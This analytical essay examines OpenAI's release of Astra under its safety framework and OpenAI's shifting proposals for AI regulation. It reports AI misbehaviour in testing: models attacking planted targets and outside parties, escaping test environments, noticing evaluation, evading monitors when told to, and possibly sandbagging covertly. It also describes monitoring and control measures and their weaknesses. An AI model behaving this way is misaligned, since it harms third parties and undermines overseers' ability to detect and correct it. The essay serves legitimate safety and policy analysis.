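Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests written to get round its training, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models wrote these requests, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes the score more credible. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less fair, because OpenAI designed the requests to defeat earlier models. Refusals at this rate would also be poor protection by themselves, since an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, monitors suspicious accounts more closely, and limits who can use the model's full abilities. When asked to build demonstration exploits, Astra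 completes 2.4% of tasks for ordinary users and 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Four private companies tried to break the whole system before release, with more information than an ordinary user would have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and says it has addressed them.

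To assess the risk of unauthorised attacks, OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents had been working on in July, and planted a tempting target in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave the target alone even if it repeatedly fails the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test after the break-in and says it did not train Astra on imitations of it, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

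The zero result comes from a narrow test with two planted services. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The UK institute had already seen failures before the release, when it gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside parties in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it is unclear how it would behave in a real one.

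The same doubt applies to the good results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI's second line of defence is monitoring. Automated systems read Astra's written reasoning, check its actions and alert staff to anything suspicious. Inside the company, staff are supposed to pause any activity that triggers the most serious kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6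 Sol. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The company also wrote that if Astra tried sandbagging covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Under version 2, the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards must hold up despite any ability to undermine them that testers find. OpenAI answers that Astra showed this ability mostly when told to, that its most destructive actions would be visible without access to its reasoning, and that alignment is the main protection anyway. OpenAI may be right, but its case then depends on Astra's alignment, which Apollo thought the tests could not establish.

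### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI can say that it never had a model rated Critical without sufficient safeguards, because it announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It had also begun restricting work on Astra more than three weeks earlier, when it only suspected that the model might be Critical, and it accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It had to continue some training to learn whether the new controls worked.

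The rule is to "halt further development", but OpenAI did not stop developing Astra in August. It continued smaller-scale training and the evaluations that met its new controls, and it restarted its big run four days before announcing the rating. Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule takes effect. If it applies only after a formal finding, OpenAI can keep training a model for as long as it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and the halt may never take effect. Version 2 requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it does not mention the earlier halt that Zvi had wanted. The partial pause is defensible if the rule requires a formal finding, though it is not what most people would have expected from the rule's wording.

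It is also unclear whether OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. Its closest public statement is in *Path to Astra*, which says that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI has described these aims and many of the measures it took, but it has not published a counterpart to the High appendix or said how well the measures must work. The internal Safeguards Report may be more exact.

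OpenAI rated and released Astra under version 2, two weeks after saying it would revise that version. No version 3 appears to have been published by early December 2026. Version 2 described the update only as "expected", so OpenAI did not strictly break a promise. Still, the reason to write a standard early is that nobody yet knows which model it will delay, and OpenAI decided what was sufficient for Critical capability while a finished model was waiting for release.

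### Who made the decision

According to the system card's one sentence on the launch decision, the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. This is the usual procedure under version 2. OpenAI does not say what the group recommended, whether anyone dissented, or who "we" refers to in the statement that "we determined" Astra to be Critical.

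OpenAI did not mention the SSC in any of its four announcements between August 7 and September 3. Kolter's testimony in May suggests that the SSC may well have reviewed Astra, but the public record doesn't show whether it did or what it concluded.

Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote on the rating. They included Irregular, Apollo, the UK institute and SecureBio, which tested the model's biological capabilities. OpenAI rated those capabilities High. Some testers were short of time. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving when it worked as an agent, and said it was making no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall.

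A dispute in October raised the question of how freely OpenAI's staff can talk to such testers. On October 9, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The details of what the researchers shared are not public,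 so outsiders cannot judge whose account is right. But version 2 does not guarantee METR access, and what METR can find out depends heavily on what OpenAI lets its employees tell it.

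## Outside bodies: from an IAEA-style agency to federal preemption

On May 16, 2023, seven months before OpenAI published its first framework, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and withdraw the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, and audits by independent experts.

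Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took the idea further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects that tried to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a weapons programme itself.

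The proposed AI authority would have been stronger than the IAEA, on which it was modeled. It would have covered any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could have inspected systems, required audits, tested compliance with safety standards, and restricted how widely a developer deployed a system. The three men did not say where the threshold should be or who should set it. They suggested that companies voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme first, and that individual countries then implement it. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, with the new authority backing the agreement.

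Companies and open-source projects would not have needed licences or audits for systems below the threshold. OpenAI put 2023's systems far below it, comparing their risks to those of other internet technologies. The proposal, though strict, would therefore not have restricted anything the company was then selling.

### From a licence to a voluntary partnership

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

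OpenAI's own federal proposal, submitted to the White House in March 2025, was much weaker than a licence. It would not have stopped a company from releasing a model that worried the government. Developers in a voluntary partnership would share their knowledge and give the government access to their models. In return, they would get relief from state AI laws through federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year.

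In 2023, Altman's first recommendation to senators was to create a licensing agency. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He asked for one light-touch federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules.

Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House had passed as part of a budget bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating federal safety rules, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that replaced state rules with federal ones.

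### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI returned to the idea of mandatory oversight on June 2, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Its main institution would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, and give it access to classified computing systems.

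Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess each model's abilities, its safeguards and the resulting risk. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

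Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following their own safety frameworks. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out separate technical assessments of models used only inside the company and of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors. Companies that broke the rules on safety, transparency or reporting would face enforceable consequences. The blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability.

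With this framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still regulate matters such as child safety and electricity. OpenAI calls this sequence "reverse federalism", because the states try out rules that Congress then adopts.

The three state laws in question mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on a model before releasing it, notify the state of critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 in much the same terms.

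California and New York can penalise a developer for breaking these rules, but neither state decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. New York came close to doing so with a bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

### Trading state rules for an adviser

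The current disclosure laws do not let the states block releases, and OpenAI wants Congress to keep the laws' main requirements. It is therefore not quite fair to object that the blueprint would replace the states' current binding rules with an adviser that companies could ignore. The states would lose more in future, because preemption would prevent any of them from passing a bill like SB 1047.

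*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critical markup of the OpenAI blueprint with the same title, found that Congress could enact some parts of the blueprint quickly while others would take years to build. It also found that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the organisations that would do the assessing. OpenAI makes preemption conditional on a "comprehensive" federal framework, but it does not say that CAISI must be testing models by then. State laws could therefore lapse before CAISI had enough staff to run the mandatory tests.

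The consequences of a bad evaluation are also unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts CAISI's role with another framework, under which releases that fail can be blocked or reversed. Under the blueprint, OpenAI could have released GPT-6 Astra even if CAISI had found its safeguards inadequate, provided OpenAI published the finding and its response. Federal agencies would have to avoid models without a recognised evaluation, but the blueprint does not explicitly bar them from using a model that did badly in one.

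Publicity would still have some effect, because few companies would want to release a model despite a published federal warning, especially if someone harmed by the model could later quote the warning in court. But companies would feel the most pressure to go ahead when a rival was about to release something similar, which is also when a veto would be most useful.

The deadline could cause problems even if the developer cooperates. Even the UK AI Security Institute did not finish all its tests of Astra. OpenAI does not say whether the deadline would be extended if the developer caused a delay, for instance by providing access late.

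OpenAI gives three main reasons for its design. The risks are national and often international, so one set of rules makes more sense than many. The federal government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no private company can match. And a new institution needs time to become competent, so Congress should add to its responsibilities gradually. OpenAI also prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

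The argument about capacity is a good reason not to give CAISI a veto in its first year, but a weaker reason to rule one out in principle, as OpenAI does. The argument about expertise actually favors a veto, because if only the government can see the classified evidence on weapons, it should be better placed than the developer to judge whether a model's help with them is dangerous.

OpenAI's tone became more urgent in September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He acknowledged that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for these risks. He endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that could assess AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills,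 and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He also wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) overstates the change, since OpenAI had already asked for binding rules in June. Its support for more state laws in the meantime was new. Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged members to pass one before adjourning. No comprehensive federal law on frontier AI safety appears to have passed by early December 2026.

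### Back to the international level

OpenAI had also returned to the idea of a global body. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), published six days after the blueprint, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work could catch up. They did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or whether the organisation could impose one.

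The September proposals were more practical. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued that the United States should lead work on common standards. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the company wanted national AI safety institutes to help set these standards through CAISI, with shared ways of classifying and reporting incidents. Two days later, Altman asked the UN Security Council for common methods of testing models and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

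OpenAI wanted the United States to lead this effort. But the day before Altman's briefing, President Trump told the UN that the country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. As an example, they cited OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

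They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. A single number would be harder to argue about than a phrase like "many hardened real-world critical systems". But perplexity measures general ability rather than any particular danger, and a model can learn to use tools or break into computers without getting better at predicting text. Developers would also have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of their training data.

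Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism has some merit if developers decide for themselves when a limit may move, but it is too harsh if somebody independent decides.

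### How far OpenAI's position moved

The proposals differ most in who could stop a developer that wanted to go ahead.

| Proposal | Who would judge the model | Who could stop the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | A federal agency and independent auditors | The agency, by withdrawing a licence |
| Superintelligence post, May 2023 | An international authority | The authority, by restricting deployment |
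| White House submission, March 2025 | The developer, with voluntary government testing | Nobody outside the company |
| Federal blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody outside the company, though it could face penalties for breaking the rules |
| Global organisation, June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified, beyond "coordinated action" |
| Standards paper and UN briefing, September 2026 | Countries, using common tests | Not specified |
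| Shared limits, November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI reversed its position on national oversight between 2023 and 2025, and has since partly returned to its earlier position. It again wants the government to test models whether or not the developer agrees, but no longer wants the government to be able to refuse permission.

In 2023, Altman proposed the licensing agency to the United States Senate, and the superintelligence post treated action by individual countries as a step towards the global scheme. If OpenAI argued that it had always wanted light national rules and a strong international authority, this record wouldn't support it.

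A better defence is that the 2023 post concerned future systems and exempted those of the time. OpenAI can argue that today's models still fall short of superintelligence, so the strict regime should not apply yet. That would explain why it still exempts current models from a veto, but not why its plans for superintelligence no longer include one. Under the 2023 proposal, an international authority would have placed restrictions on developers, whereas in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits for superintelligence without naming anyone who could enforce them.

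OpenAI's international aims have been steadier. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published between the two periods, had already raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down as it neared self-improving systems. Altman's view that governments should make the most important decisions has also persisted. The blueprint says that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the safeguards, but it leaves each release decision to the company.

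### What governments have done without waiting

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case would have a court judge OpenAI's precautions, though only after the harm. A federal law that preempted state safety statutes might also block lawsuits like this one, depending on how Congress worded it.

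The European Commission has a power that OpenAI would deny to CAISI. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the Act exempts research.
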